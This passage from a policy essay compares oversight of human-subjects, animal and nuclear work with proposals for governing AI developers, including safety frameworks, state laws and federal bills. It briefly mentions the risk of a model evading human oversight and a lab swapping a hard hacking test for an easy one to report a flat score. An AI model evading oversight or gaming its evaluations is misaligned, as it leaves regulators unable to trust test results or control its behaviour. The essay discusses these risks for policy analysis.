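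OHRP's team looked beyond this one study to the whole system. Over three days, it examined the files of more than 60 protocols and the available minutes since 1998, interviewed board members and staff, and listened to recordings of two meetings. It found that most new protocols, and nearly all those due for continuing review, were "neither individually presented nor discussed" at any board's meetings. The medical school's two boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

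A smaller executive subcommittee had been looking at applications before the meetings. Hopkins defended this as triage that identified the important issues. OHRP did not object to subcommittees as such, but its team unanimously concluded that this one was replacing the full boards for most studies.

### The suspension and the conditions for lifting it

OHRP suspended the assurance on July 19. The seven institutions had to stop all their federally supported research on people, though volunteers already enrolled could continue if it was in their best interests. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002) reports that about 2,400 protocols were suspended. The suspension did not affect the school of public health or the university's Homewood campus.

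California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reports that the suspended studies involved at least 15,000 patients and volunteers. Hopkins called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous" and said it could endanger patients in clinical trials. Maryland's two senators asked the health secretary not to suspend anything until Hopkins had explained itself.

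On July 21, Hopkins sent OHRP a plan to correct the problems, and OHRP (2001) reinstated the assurance the next day. But OHRP let only two groups of studies resume immediately. One was low-risk research that had properly gone through expedited review. The other was research that a full board had approved within the past year, if the minutes recorded an individual review and vote. Everything else had to wait until a board reviewed it at a meeting. Hopkins also had to send OHRP monthly progress reports.

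The missing minutes now mattered because a study couldn't restart without a record of its review. In April 2002, *Hopkins Medicine moving past 'most taxing of years'* (Bor, 2002) reported that the boards should catch up with the delayed studies by that summer. The assurance's suspension lasted three days, but some of the research probably waited most of a year.

### Why the documents did not reveal the problem

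OHRP already had Hopkins's assurance and written procedures before Roche died. It had also written to Hopkins in October 2000, partly about continuing review, and Hopkins had replied with a report that December. OHRP hadn't answered the report by the July inspection, and Hopkins complained about the delay.

In explaining its findings, OHRP conceded that none of these documents had revealed that most new studies were not getting full-board review. The documents did suggest problems with continuing review, but not how serious they were. OHRP established both points only through the site visit. An institution can sign an assurance in good faith and still be breaking the rules. Hopkins may not have been hiding anything, because its staff seem to have believed that the subcommittee's work counted as proper review.

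However, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), from Congress's audit office, reports that HHS oversees about 2,300 IRBs in the United States and that few of them are inspected. One agency within HHS aims for three or four routine inspections a year, though it isn't the only agency that inspects IRBs.

An inspector of an AI lab might have an easier job, since computers can log every run automatically. If a lab promised that a safety reviewer would examine every test of its strongest model, the inspector could compare the list of tests with the times at which reviewers opened the files. Fifty approvals in one minute would show, as clearly as the recordings at Hopkins did, that reviews were not happening as promised. The inspector would still need access to the logs and a way to check that they were complete.

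### When review of every study exists only in name

The rules required a separate decision on each study that wasn't exempt, and Hopkins's boards formally made those decisions. In practice, most studies got something closer to a standing approval, in which the full board trusted whatever its subcommittee sent it.

OHRP wrote that many of its findings "may be indicative" of overburdened IRBs, and that so much research called for more than two boards at the medical school, along with more staff. As a rough calculation, suppose the two boards had to decide on 1,000 studies a year at full meetings, well under half of the 2,400 that OHRP later suspended. That would be 750 studies in nine months. Over 21 meetings, they would have to decide on about 36 studies a meeting, which would take six hours at ten minutes each.

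OHRP's concern about workload was specifically about the medical school's boards, but Bayview's separate board approved the hexamethonium study. Overwork therefore explains the lack of discussion at the medical school better than it explains Bayview's failure to find the published warnings.

The suspension added to the boards' work. They met almost every weekday in late July to review the suspended studies, this time discussing each one individually. In October, OHRP (2001) praised Bayview's reviews but found serious faults in the medical school's. One board approved a study after the investigator had told its members that they didn't have the whole protocol. At another meeting, a board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present, although the chair had expressed a wish for one. At that same meeting, an investigator who wasn't a board member added a study to the agenda and acted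 as its main reviewer. The board approved the study even though apparently nobody else had read the documents.

A rule can require reviewers to discuss each study, but it can't guarantee that they have read the file. If an AI lab required its reviewers to approve 100,000 runs a year but gave them time to examine only 5,000, they would probably find a shortcut much like the subcommittee at Hopkins. It would be safer to delegate the routine decisions openly, as the Common Rule allows for low-risk studies, so that everyone knows which runs received a full review.

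### How long a suspension can last

Suspending an assurance is powerful because it stops all the research the assurance covers at once, including studies in which nothing went wrong. This also makes a suspension hard to sustain. Some of the patients at Hopkins were receiving treatment through trials, and every day of the suspension delayed research that might have been safe. Relias Media's *Public says no such thing as too much regulation* quotes Steven Belknap, a pharmacologist at the University of Illinois, who argued that volunteers would move to other sites, many with less qualified IRBs.

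A more recent case lasted much longer. In 2021, a participant assigned to the placebo in a depression trial at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide. OHRP's *Determination Letter* (2023) describes how the research team had taken this person and several others off their psychiatric medication so they could enroll. The IRB-approved protocol didn't include this step.

OHRP restricted the institute's assurance. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital* reports that the institute halted 417 studies and had voluntarily paused its human research before the federal order. The restriction was in place by August 2023, and HHS lifted it in January 2025, at least 17 months later. By then the institute had arranged for outside IRBs to take over its studies. It had also agreed to a visit before each study began recruiting and to checks after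 the first participant enrolled, after the third enrolled, and at six months.

So a regulator can keep a restriction in place for more than a year, at least at an institution with far fewer studies than Hopkins. These safeguards also address the original failure more directly than another promise would, because the monitors compare what researchers do with what the IRB approved. But Lisa Buchanan, who led OHRP's compliance division at the time, estimated that the investigation took 60–70% of her staff's time, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. An office in that position can't investigate many institutions at once.

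The conditions at Hopkins suggest a way to make suspensions easier to sustain. OHRP let a study resume if there was a record of proper review, so it could keep pressure on the institution without holding back all the research. A regulator of AI labs might need to make a similar distinction, since a suspended lab would still have to test and repair models that the public was already using. The regulator could do this only if the lab had kept good records from the start.

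### Whether the threat produced reform

The Hopkins case also supports a more favorable view of suspensions. OHRP had written to Hopkins about its concerns nine months before the suspension, yet the medical school had only two boards in July 2001. After OHRP suspended the assurance, Hopkins drew up a full reform plan in two days. By August 2002, the medical school had four boards, more staff, new review procedures and a training program for everyone involved. OHRP (2002) described the result as a "markedly enhanced system" and removed the remaining restrictions.

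A sanction can work even if the institution thinks it is unfair. Hopkins's leaders were angry at first. The dean, Edward Miller, publicly called the suspension "draconian" and still thought it extreme when Bor interviewed him the following spring. But OHRP's director, Greg Koski, told Bor that Miller had come to accept that Hopkins had serious problems to fix.

The suspension was probably a major reason Hopkins made the changes so quickly, though Roche's death and the publicity around it would have pushed Hopkins in the same direction. It is less clear whether the changes made research safer. Most of the improvements OHRP listed were in staffing, training and procedures, which are easier to observe than whether a board would now catch a study like the one that killed Roche. Adding boards did at least reduce the number of studies each one handled.

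There is less evidence that suspensions improve institutions that only hear about them. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes a series of shutdowns that began at Duke University's medical center in May 1999 and reached seven more research centers within a year. Research administrators started paying closer attention to their IRBs than they had in two decades. Yet more than two years after the Duke shutdown, Hopkins, whose medical school received more NIH money than any other, still had boards that didn't discuss most of their studies.

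## Approving an AI developer's safety procedures

Leading AI developers don't have to sign assurances because they have no research grants to lose. The largest have instead written safety frameworks, at first voluntarily, and several governments now require them. In a framework, a developer lists the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the tests that would reveal them, and what it will do if a model has them. The flaw-finding lab might commit to guarding a model's weights more closely and delaying its release once the model can break into well-defended systems without human help.

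An AI company's safety framework works much like a standing approval that the company gives itself. Teams can experiment freely while a model stays below the framework's thresholds, and a test result above one of them is the change trigger. The company writes the rules it promises to follow, unlike a university that signs an assurance, which promises to follow the government's rules. So it matters a good deal whether anyone outside the company has to approve them.

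### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest argument for making the company the target of regulation. Dean Ball co-wrote it shortly before he joined the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Under entity-based regulation, the law applies to a company because of some feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, and covers its risky activities as a whole. The argument has five main premises.

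First, no technical property reliably identifies dangerous models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which did better on hard problems partly because it spent longer working on each one. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

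Second, even computing power is hard to measure. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and it isn't obvious whether that computation counts toward the second model. It also isn't obvious whether to count the work twice when a run fails and engineers restart it from a checkpoint. A law could settle both questions, but the answers would need frequent revision, and two states might answer them differently.

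Third, a law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would apply too late, because these properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. It would also give companies a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring a company under the law.

Fourth, some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's powerful training method, or someone it hired might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also own a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from using them together.

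Finally, companies are easier to identify than models and change more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

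These premises make a strong case against using a model's properties to decide which companies a law covers. They are less decisive about what a reviewer should examine at a covered company. A law could apply only to companies that spend $1 billion a year and still require them to get permission for each new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this, since the requirements they consider possible range from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's.

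Their own example needs no definition of a "new model". A covered company would disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. Between those disclosures, it would report any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or to risk severe harm, whether it involved a new model, a new training method or new software around an old model. This approach also fits research better than a rule about releases, because an experiment can be dangerous without producing anything the company would sell.

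### A good company with a bad project

Someone could accept all five premises and still object that a well-run organization can have one badly run project. Johns Hopkins was among the most respected medical institutions in the country when Ellen Roche volunteered, and the danger came from the details of a single study. An AI developer might have a capable safety officer, a detailed framework and a clean audit while one of its teams leaves a strong model running overnight with working credentials for a real network.

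Ball and Ramakrishnan don't address this objection directly, but their proposal contains part of an answer. They suggest that a covered company might have to bring in independent safety auditors for decisions that its own procedures class as especially risky. The company's most dangerous projects would then be reviewed in addition to the regulator's review of the organization. The objection therefore applies mainly to a regime that reviews only the organization. The proposal still has the problem that the company decides which decisions are risky, as laboratories do when they classify their own biological work.

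One objection to the spending threshold is that a company could try to stay under it by splitting its research among subsidiaries. The reply is that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt at evasion would be obvious. This seems right, and a statute could easily apply the threshold to the combined spending of all affiliated companies.

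The second objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan find more worrying, is that small teams may do dangerous work. Five people could fine-tune a freely available model on working computer attacks for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. If models well behind the frontier became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, entity-based regulation wouldn't be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They fear that strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend heavy investment in defenses instead.

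Britain's biosafety rules don't have this gap, because work with a class 3 organism needs consent whatever the laboratory's size. But regulators can recognize a class 3 organism more easily than a comparably dangerous AI model, so this approach would be hard to apply to AI. An entity-based law may still be worthwhile, since the newest dangers are likely to appear first at the largest companies. It would be a mistake to treat companies below the threshold as having passed a review, because the system doesn't cover them.

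### What Europe, California and New York require

The European Union reviews both the organization and each model. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and they can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a safety framework and gives a copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It also sends the office a report on each covered model, normally before putting the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer assessed and the test results, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

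The code lets a developer skip some of the usual work, including evaluation by outsiders, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed in full. To qualify, the new model must not raise materially different risks, must score no higher on suitable quick tests, and must have no known differences, for example in design or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the danger.

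This resembles NIH's plan to let biosafety committees rely on an earlier decision about a weakened strain, except that the AI developer itself judges whether the two models are alike. The rule would suit a slightly cheaper version of an old model but would help little with a new flagship, which a company usually builds because it expects higher scores.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this combination of compute and revenue triggers a sensible intermediate step.

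Nobody in California's government approves the framework. A developer can change it at any time, and has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new version with its reasons. The flaw-finding lab could therefore relax a rule, run the newly permitted test the next day, and publish its reasons weeks later. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework, but the lab would not be in violation if it changed the rule first.

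New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban, which was the main provision that could have let the state judge a company's precautions inadequate. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

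| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer submits | A framework and a report on each model, both to the AI Office | A published framework and a published report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Whether anyone approves it first | No, though the Commission can later investigate, restrict a model or impose a fine | No | No |
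| How often the developer renews it | It reassesses the framework at least yearly, and updates reports on its most capable models about every six months | It reviews the framework at least yearly | It reviews the framework at least yearly |
| Whether it reaches unreleased models | Partly, because risk assessment starts during development but the report is tied to the market | Yes, through the framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, in much the same way |

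The last row matters most for research. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable how far European officials could examine a laboratory's experiments. California's rules are more explicit about models that only employees use. A company's framework there must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and the company normally sends the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments every three months.

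Such a summary covers a quarter's work and arrives after much of it is done. It could alert officials to a worrying trend, but it wouldn't give anyone a chance to stop the flaw-finding lab's next test.

Illinois has a similar law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

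### Following a framework and having a good one

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, bases its proposed system on the difference between following a safety framework and having a good one. A company can fully comply with a weak framework or ignore an excellent one. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, "compliance assurance" means checking that a developer does what its framework requires, and "adequacy assurance" means checking that the framework meets the government's minimum standards. ARI says the state laws don't guarantee adequacy.

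The two checks need different skills and different evidence. Someone checking compliance could compare the framework with the company's records, much as OHRP's team compared Hopkins's duties with its minutes. If the flaw-finding lab promised to test every checkpoint for hacking skill, a patient auditor with access to the logs could find out whether it did. An expert would have to judge whether hacking skill was the right thing to test, or whether the threshold was too high, and experts may disagree.

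ARI would therefore let private firms take over part of the compliance work once enough competent ones exist, but would never delegate judgments of adequacy. At first, government staff would do both. One team would test models, and another would continuously examine each developer's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI points out that each team could catch what the other missed. The testers might find that a model had crossed a threshold and the company had done nothing, while the examiners might find that the company had never run the tests.

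The proposal also offers a way to oversee many experiments without approving them. Every quarter, developers would tell the government how much of their computing power went to AI research that ran without a person directing it, and what share of the results a human had examined. They would report significant changes within four business days. If the examined share of results from the hypothetical lab's 100,000 runs fell from 20% to 2%, a regulator could learn of this important change without reading any experiment plans. But the regulator couldn't tell from the figure whether humans were examining the right results.

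ARI's standards could become stricter over time, but the safety margin could never fall below the level already set. This would stop a developer from relaxing its own rules below the government's floor. It could also make an early mistake permanent, a risk that ARI doesn't discuss at length. Gene-transfer trials kept their extra federal review for years after most experts thought it unnecessary. The problem is smaller than it first appears, because ARI allows technical requirements to loosen if safety science improves, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

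### Three federal bills with different units of review

No federal law requires any of this yet, but in practice the federal government has been deciding on releases model by model. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and complains that the criteria are unspecified. Developers in this position face a separate decision on each model, with no published rules to help them predict it.

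Three bills would replace this arrangement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what a reviewer would examine and when.

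#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to reviewing the organization. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as co-leader. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text describes in detail how such a system could work.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Such a company also needs a published framework, a yearly audit and an annual registration if it and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over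 the same period. Rep. Obernolte's office quoted a supporter who praised the bill for tying coverage to research spending so that smaller innovators could avoid red tape. However, a company that spent billions on many smaller models would be exempt, because every tier requires a model above the operations threshold.

Each year, an outside auditor with no financial stake in the developer reports whether it has substantially followed its framework and describes any material deviations. Developers in the top tier must also hire a licensed verification organization. At least every six months, this organization reports whether the developer's framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including the risk from models that only employees use.

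The bill defines "acceptable" as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. European officials similarly weigh harm against benefit before they authorize an animal experiment, but they review a single project with a stated aim and a known procedure. A verifier would have to estimate a general-purpose model's benefits across the whole economy and compare them with the small chance of a disaster. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a company that believed its model would cure many diseases might find almost any risk acceptable.

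The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That rule might instead encourage verifiers to report every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. ARI's plan would pass the fees through a fund run by the regulator and eventually have the government assign a second verifier.

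Each year, the regular schedule for a company in the top tier includes one review of the framework, one compliance audit, at least two adequacy reports and usually four summaries of internal risks. If the hypothetical lab were in that tier, it would produce about one scheduled document for every 12,500 runs, plus a report on each release. This is a light burden for a company of that size, and almost every experiment would go ahead without anyone outside the company knowing about it.

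The July bill would not have made research wait for any of these documents. Under its definition, a model is substantially modified only if the company changes how it deploys the model, such as by adding a feature or publishing the weights. A model that became far more capable in the laboratory would need no new report until its release, and giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as deployment.

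The one exception to this hands-off approach was that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use when catastrophic risk was imminent, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Unlike the revised version, the July version would also have stopped states from adding certain duties for developers. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

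#### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval for each advanced model before releasing it. Independent verification organizations would do much of the checking. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalizing what the administration already does.

This kind of approval requires a separate decision for each product, and it may be the easiest for the public to understand. It comes late as a control on research, because by the time a developer applies to release a model, it has already trained the model, tested its most dangerous skills and perhaps let hundreds of employees use it. Knowing that it will need a license could make the developer more careful before then, since an incident during testing might count against its application. But if only release requires approval, a company that keeps a powerful model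 for its own research would not have to apply.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would regulate work inside AI laboratories more than the other proposals would. Its three sponsors, including one Republican, Rep. Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in November, had set out the bill's aims, including mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

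Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. An evaluator on the premises could compare the paperwork with what people were doing, which OHRP did at Hopkins only after someone had died. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to see things as its staff do. ARI's proposal would rotate examiners and limit their ability to take jobs at the companies they examine.

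Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim argues that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Such limits could catch the combined effect of many small changes, which experiment-by-experiment review tends to miss.

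| Bill | What a reviewer examines | Who makes the judgment | Whether work has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The company's framework and practices | An auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | No, except under an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model | The government, with help from independent verifiers | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Each model, along with the company's pace and oversight | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Yes, before internal or external deployment |

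None of the bills would have a government reviewer approve individual experiments. Even under the SAFE AI Act, the decision before internal deployment would cover a model, and later experiments by the company's employees would presumably go ahead within the conditions the company had accepted. It may also be hard to say when testing ends and internal deployment begins, since a company could describe months of heavy use by its own researchers as an extended test.

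Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers the act's biggest problem. A lab that replaced its best model every four months would have done so four times by then. Some outside checking may come sooner, because the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

### Whether developers keep to their own procedures

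All these arrangements would rely partly on frameworks that companies wrote themselves, so the companies' past conduct matters. ARI says that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them. It gives no examples, and it makes the claim to support its own proposal. The public record contains a plausible example for each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though they aren't equally serious.

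OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to allow the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce any adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier framework had committed it to hold back if it couldn't adequately safeguard a more dangerous model, whatever its competitors did. The third version no longer made this promise unilaterally, and instead promised regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied to critics that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

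Both companies announced the changes openly rather than secretly breaking their rules. The cases show that a company can remove a rule when following it becomes burdensome, which is when outsiders most need it to hold. Anthropic's reasoning may be correct about a company acting alone. If so, it is a good argument for replacing reliance on voluntary frameworks with a government standard that binds every developer at once.

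In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users without the usual safety document, which it published some weeks later. Critics, including 60 British members of parliament, said Google had broken its commitments to governments to publish such information. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it was meeting its public commitments. Millions of people can use an "experimental" model, so the label seems a weak reason for delay. But publishing the document late is less serious than failing to test the model, and there is no evidence here that Google skipped the tests.

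In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in computer security. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

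A company probably knows best what it meant by its own rule, but it also has the most to gain from a narrow reading. IRBs face the same problem when an investigator and the board disagree about what a protocol permits, and the board decides. Under SB 53, the attorney general would instead have to take the company to court. A clearer rule would have helped everyone, and a reviewer who read the framework before it took effect might have asked what "highly capable" was supposed to trigger.

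ARI's claim therefore holds up in the fairly weak sense that all three companies have changed, delayed or narrowly interpreted a commitment. The record doesn't establish how often they follow their frameworks in ordinary work, because outsiders rarely see that work. ARI (2026) and other groups complained in a September letter to the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into whether companies keep their own commitments. If they are right, that also limits how confident anyone can be in ARI's claim. The yearly audits in the July FRONTIER Act would produce better evidence, since auditors would have to list material deviations whether or not they became public scandals.

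A company could also show good faith by giving up something valuable because of its own rules. For example, the flaw-finding lab might announce a new model and then shelve it after poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Giving up a release is expensive for a company in close competition with others, so the decision to do so would show, better than any published promise, that internal tests can change a commercially important decision. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the framework had forced the decision or whether managers had used their own judgment, which might differ next time. The lab would also have decided only after training the model and running the tests, so the case would be much better evidence of how a company controls its products than of whether its procedures would stop a dangerous experiment.

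## When a change needs a new review

A safety framework requires a new review when a test result crosses a threshold. Every other standing approval also needs to define which changes trigger a new review, because the work keeps changing after approval. Going outside the scope conditions should always trigger one, but a change that stays within every written limit can also need review.

One kind of trigger is a list of named changes. The flaw-finding lab might have to go back to its reviewer before connecting a practice machine to the internet, much as a Stanford lab must before adding a new study population. Another is a risk test, under which a change needs review if it makes the work more dangerous or dangerous in a different way, as in Britain's rules for modified organisms. A third is a measured limit, such as a maximum score for a model on a hacking test. If the model exceeds that score,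 the lab needs a new review, regardless of why the score rose.

Lists are easy to apply, but nobody can anticipate every important change. A risk test can cover changes nobody listed, though the people who apply it are usually the ones who want to make the change. A measured limit leaves less room for argument, but only about what it measures. Regulated fields mostly combine these approaches, and they differ in who decides whether a change is small.

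### Changes to animal research

At US institutions, an animal care and use committee approves experiments on animals and any significant changes to them. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) sorts changes by how much review they need:

| Change | Who handles it |
|---|---|
| A new species, study objective or lead investigator; more pain or distress; surgery that the animals will now survive; a location the committee doesn't oversee; an effect on staff safety | The full committee, or a member acting for it |
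| Different painkillers, anesthetics or test substances; another recognized method of euthanasia; the length, frequency, type or number of procedures | Administrators, under a policy the committee has approved, after consulting a veterinarian |
| More animals | Administrators, under an approved policy |
| Corrected spelling, new contact details, most changes of staff | Administrators, with no policy needed |
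| Fewer animals | Nobody |

This list mostly names specific changes, but "more pain or distress" is a risk test, so someone has to judge whether a change meets it.

The second row is the most useful for other fields. Suppose a researcher wants to give mice a different painkiller after surgery. If the drug is on a list the committee has approved, a veterinarian authorized by the committee confirms that the list's instructions suit these mice, and the change goes ahead. The veterinarian only verifies that the approved policy fits the case and doesn't approve the change on the committee's behalf. Any request outside the policy must go to the committee, and the veterinarian can refer any other request to it for any reason.

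The committee decides in advance, with some discretion, which changes are small. It must review its policies at least every three years, and someone must document each consultation with the veterinarian. The guidance doesn't require the committee to recheck those consultations, so a veterinarian who was too lenient might go unnoticed for some time.

An AI lab could copy this arrangement for tools. Its reviewer would approve a catalogue of tools and sealed environments, and a security engineer from outside the team would confirm that an item was still safe to use with a particular model.

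### Changes at a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant may run for decades under one license while its staff replace equipment and revise procedures. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) determines which changes the operator can make without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also covers experiments that would use equipment outside the plant's design limits or in a way that doesn't match its safety analysis.

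The operator compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains how it would cope with accidents. A change needs a license amendment if it alters the technical specifications, the operating limits in the license itself. It also needs one if it meets any of eight criteria:

- Four concern more than a minimal increase in risk. They cover how often an accident happens, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, and the consequences of each.
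- Two concern new dangers, either a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result.
- One concerns a fixed limit, and applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- One concerns the calculations, and applies if the operator departs from the report's method of evaluating safety.

Without the last criterion, an operator could switch to a more favorable calculation and then find that the risk hadn't increased. An AI lab could similarly replace a hard hacking test with an easy one and report that its model's score had barely changed.

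The operator decides whether a change meets the criteria and must write down its reasons. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of tests and changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change with a summary of the evaluation, though this interval would be far too long for AI.

NRC's inspectors check a sample of the decisions. Under a procedure from NRC (2016), they reviewed 18 to 37 of a plant's decisions every three years, chosen partly for safety significance and complexity. NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) included these decisions in a wider engineering inspection every four years, and NRC has since incorporated both into a newer procedure.

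### The steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison installed new steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The company concluded that it needed the NRC's approval only for some related changes to the technical specifications. Inspectors had reviewed the company's evaluation for one reactor beforehand and raised no issues.

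In January 2012, one of the new generators leaked. The estimated dose to a member of the public was about one two-millionth of the yearly limit, but the company found significant wear in more than 100 tubes and closed both reactors permanently in 2013. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, by three NRC managers (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), reported that a design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected.

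They concluded that the rule was still adequate. Nobody had recognized the error, so the company couldn't have considered it when deciding whether to ask for approval. Also, other requirements, not this rule, are meant to verify a design, and the NRC found that the company had violated them.

The agency's inspector general was more critical. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, a former deputy administrator of NRC's regional office told investigators that the company should have requested an amendment and that NRC would not have approved the design. The inspector general also found that the company's paperwork omitted at least 14 changes in calculation methods.

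The former official spoke with hindsight, and NRC's later inspections accepted the company's conclusion that the replacement itself needed no amendment. It is hard to know whether NRC would have found the error if the company had applied for one, since its reviewers might have relied on the same faulty calculations. But the managers' defense of the rule also points to the weakness in China's AI measures: a team that has missed a risk may not realize it needs approval.

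The description of the approved plant was unreliable too. World Nuclear News reports that inspections found many changes to the steam generators, made over 25 years, that were missing from San Onofre's safety report. The plant submitted six updates to the report in ten years, and NRC staff documented reviews of only two. Comparing a change with the approved plant is much less useful when the description of that plant is out of date.

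### A proposal to measure the increase

NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would make more use of measured limits. It would let an operator use a numerical risk model to show that a change causes only a minimal increase in accidents or malfunctions. The model combines the chances of many separate failures to estimate how often the reactor's core would be damaged and how often a large early release of radioactivity would follow. The operator could use only a model that NRC had already accepted for another purpose, and the change would have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of protection.

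The proposal would also loosen the rule on calculation methods. NRC could approve an operator's program for testing its computer models, and the operator could then adopt any new method that passed. NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from using more accurate tools, because each new method may need its own amendment. Since the program would have standing approval to clear new methods, NRC would have to be confident that it could detect a misleading one. Each type of calculation would need its own approved process.

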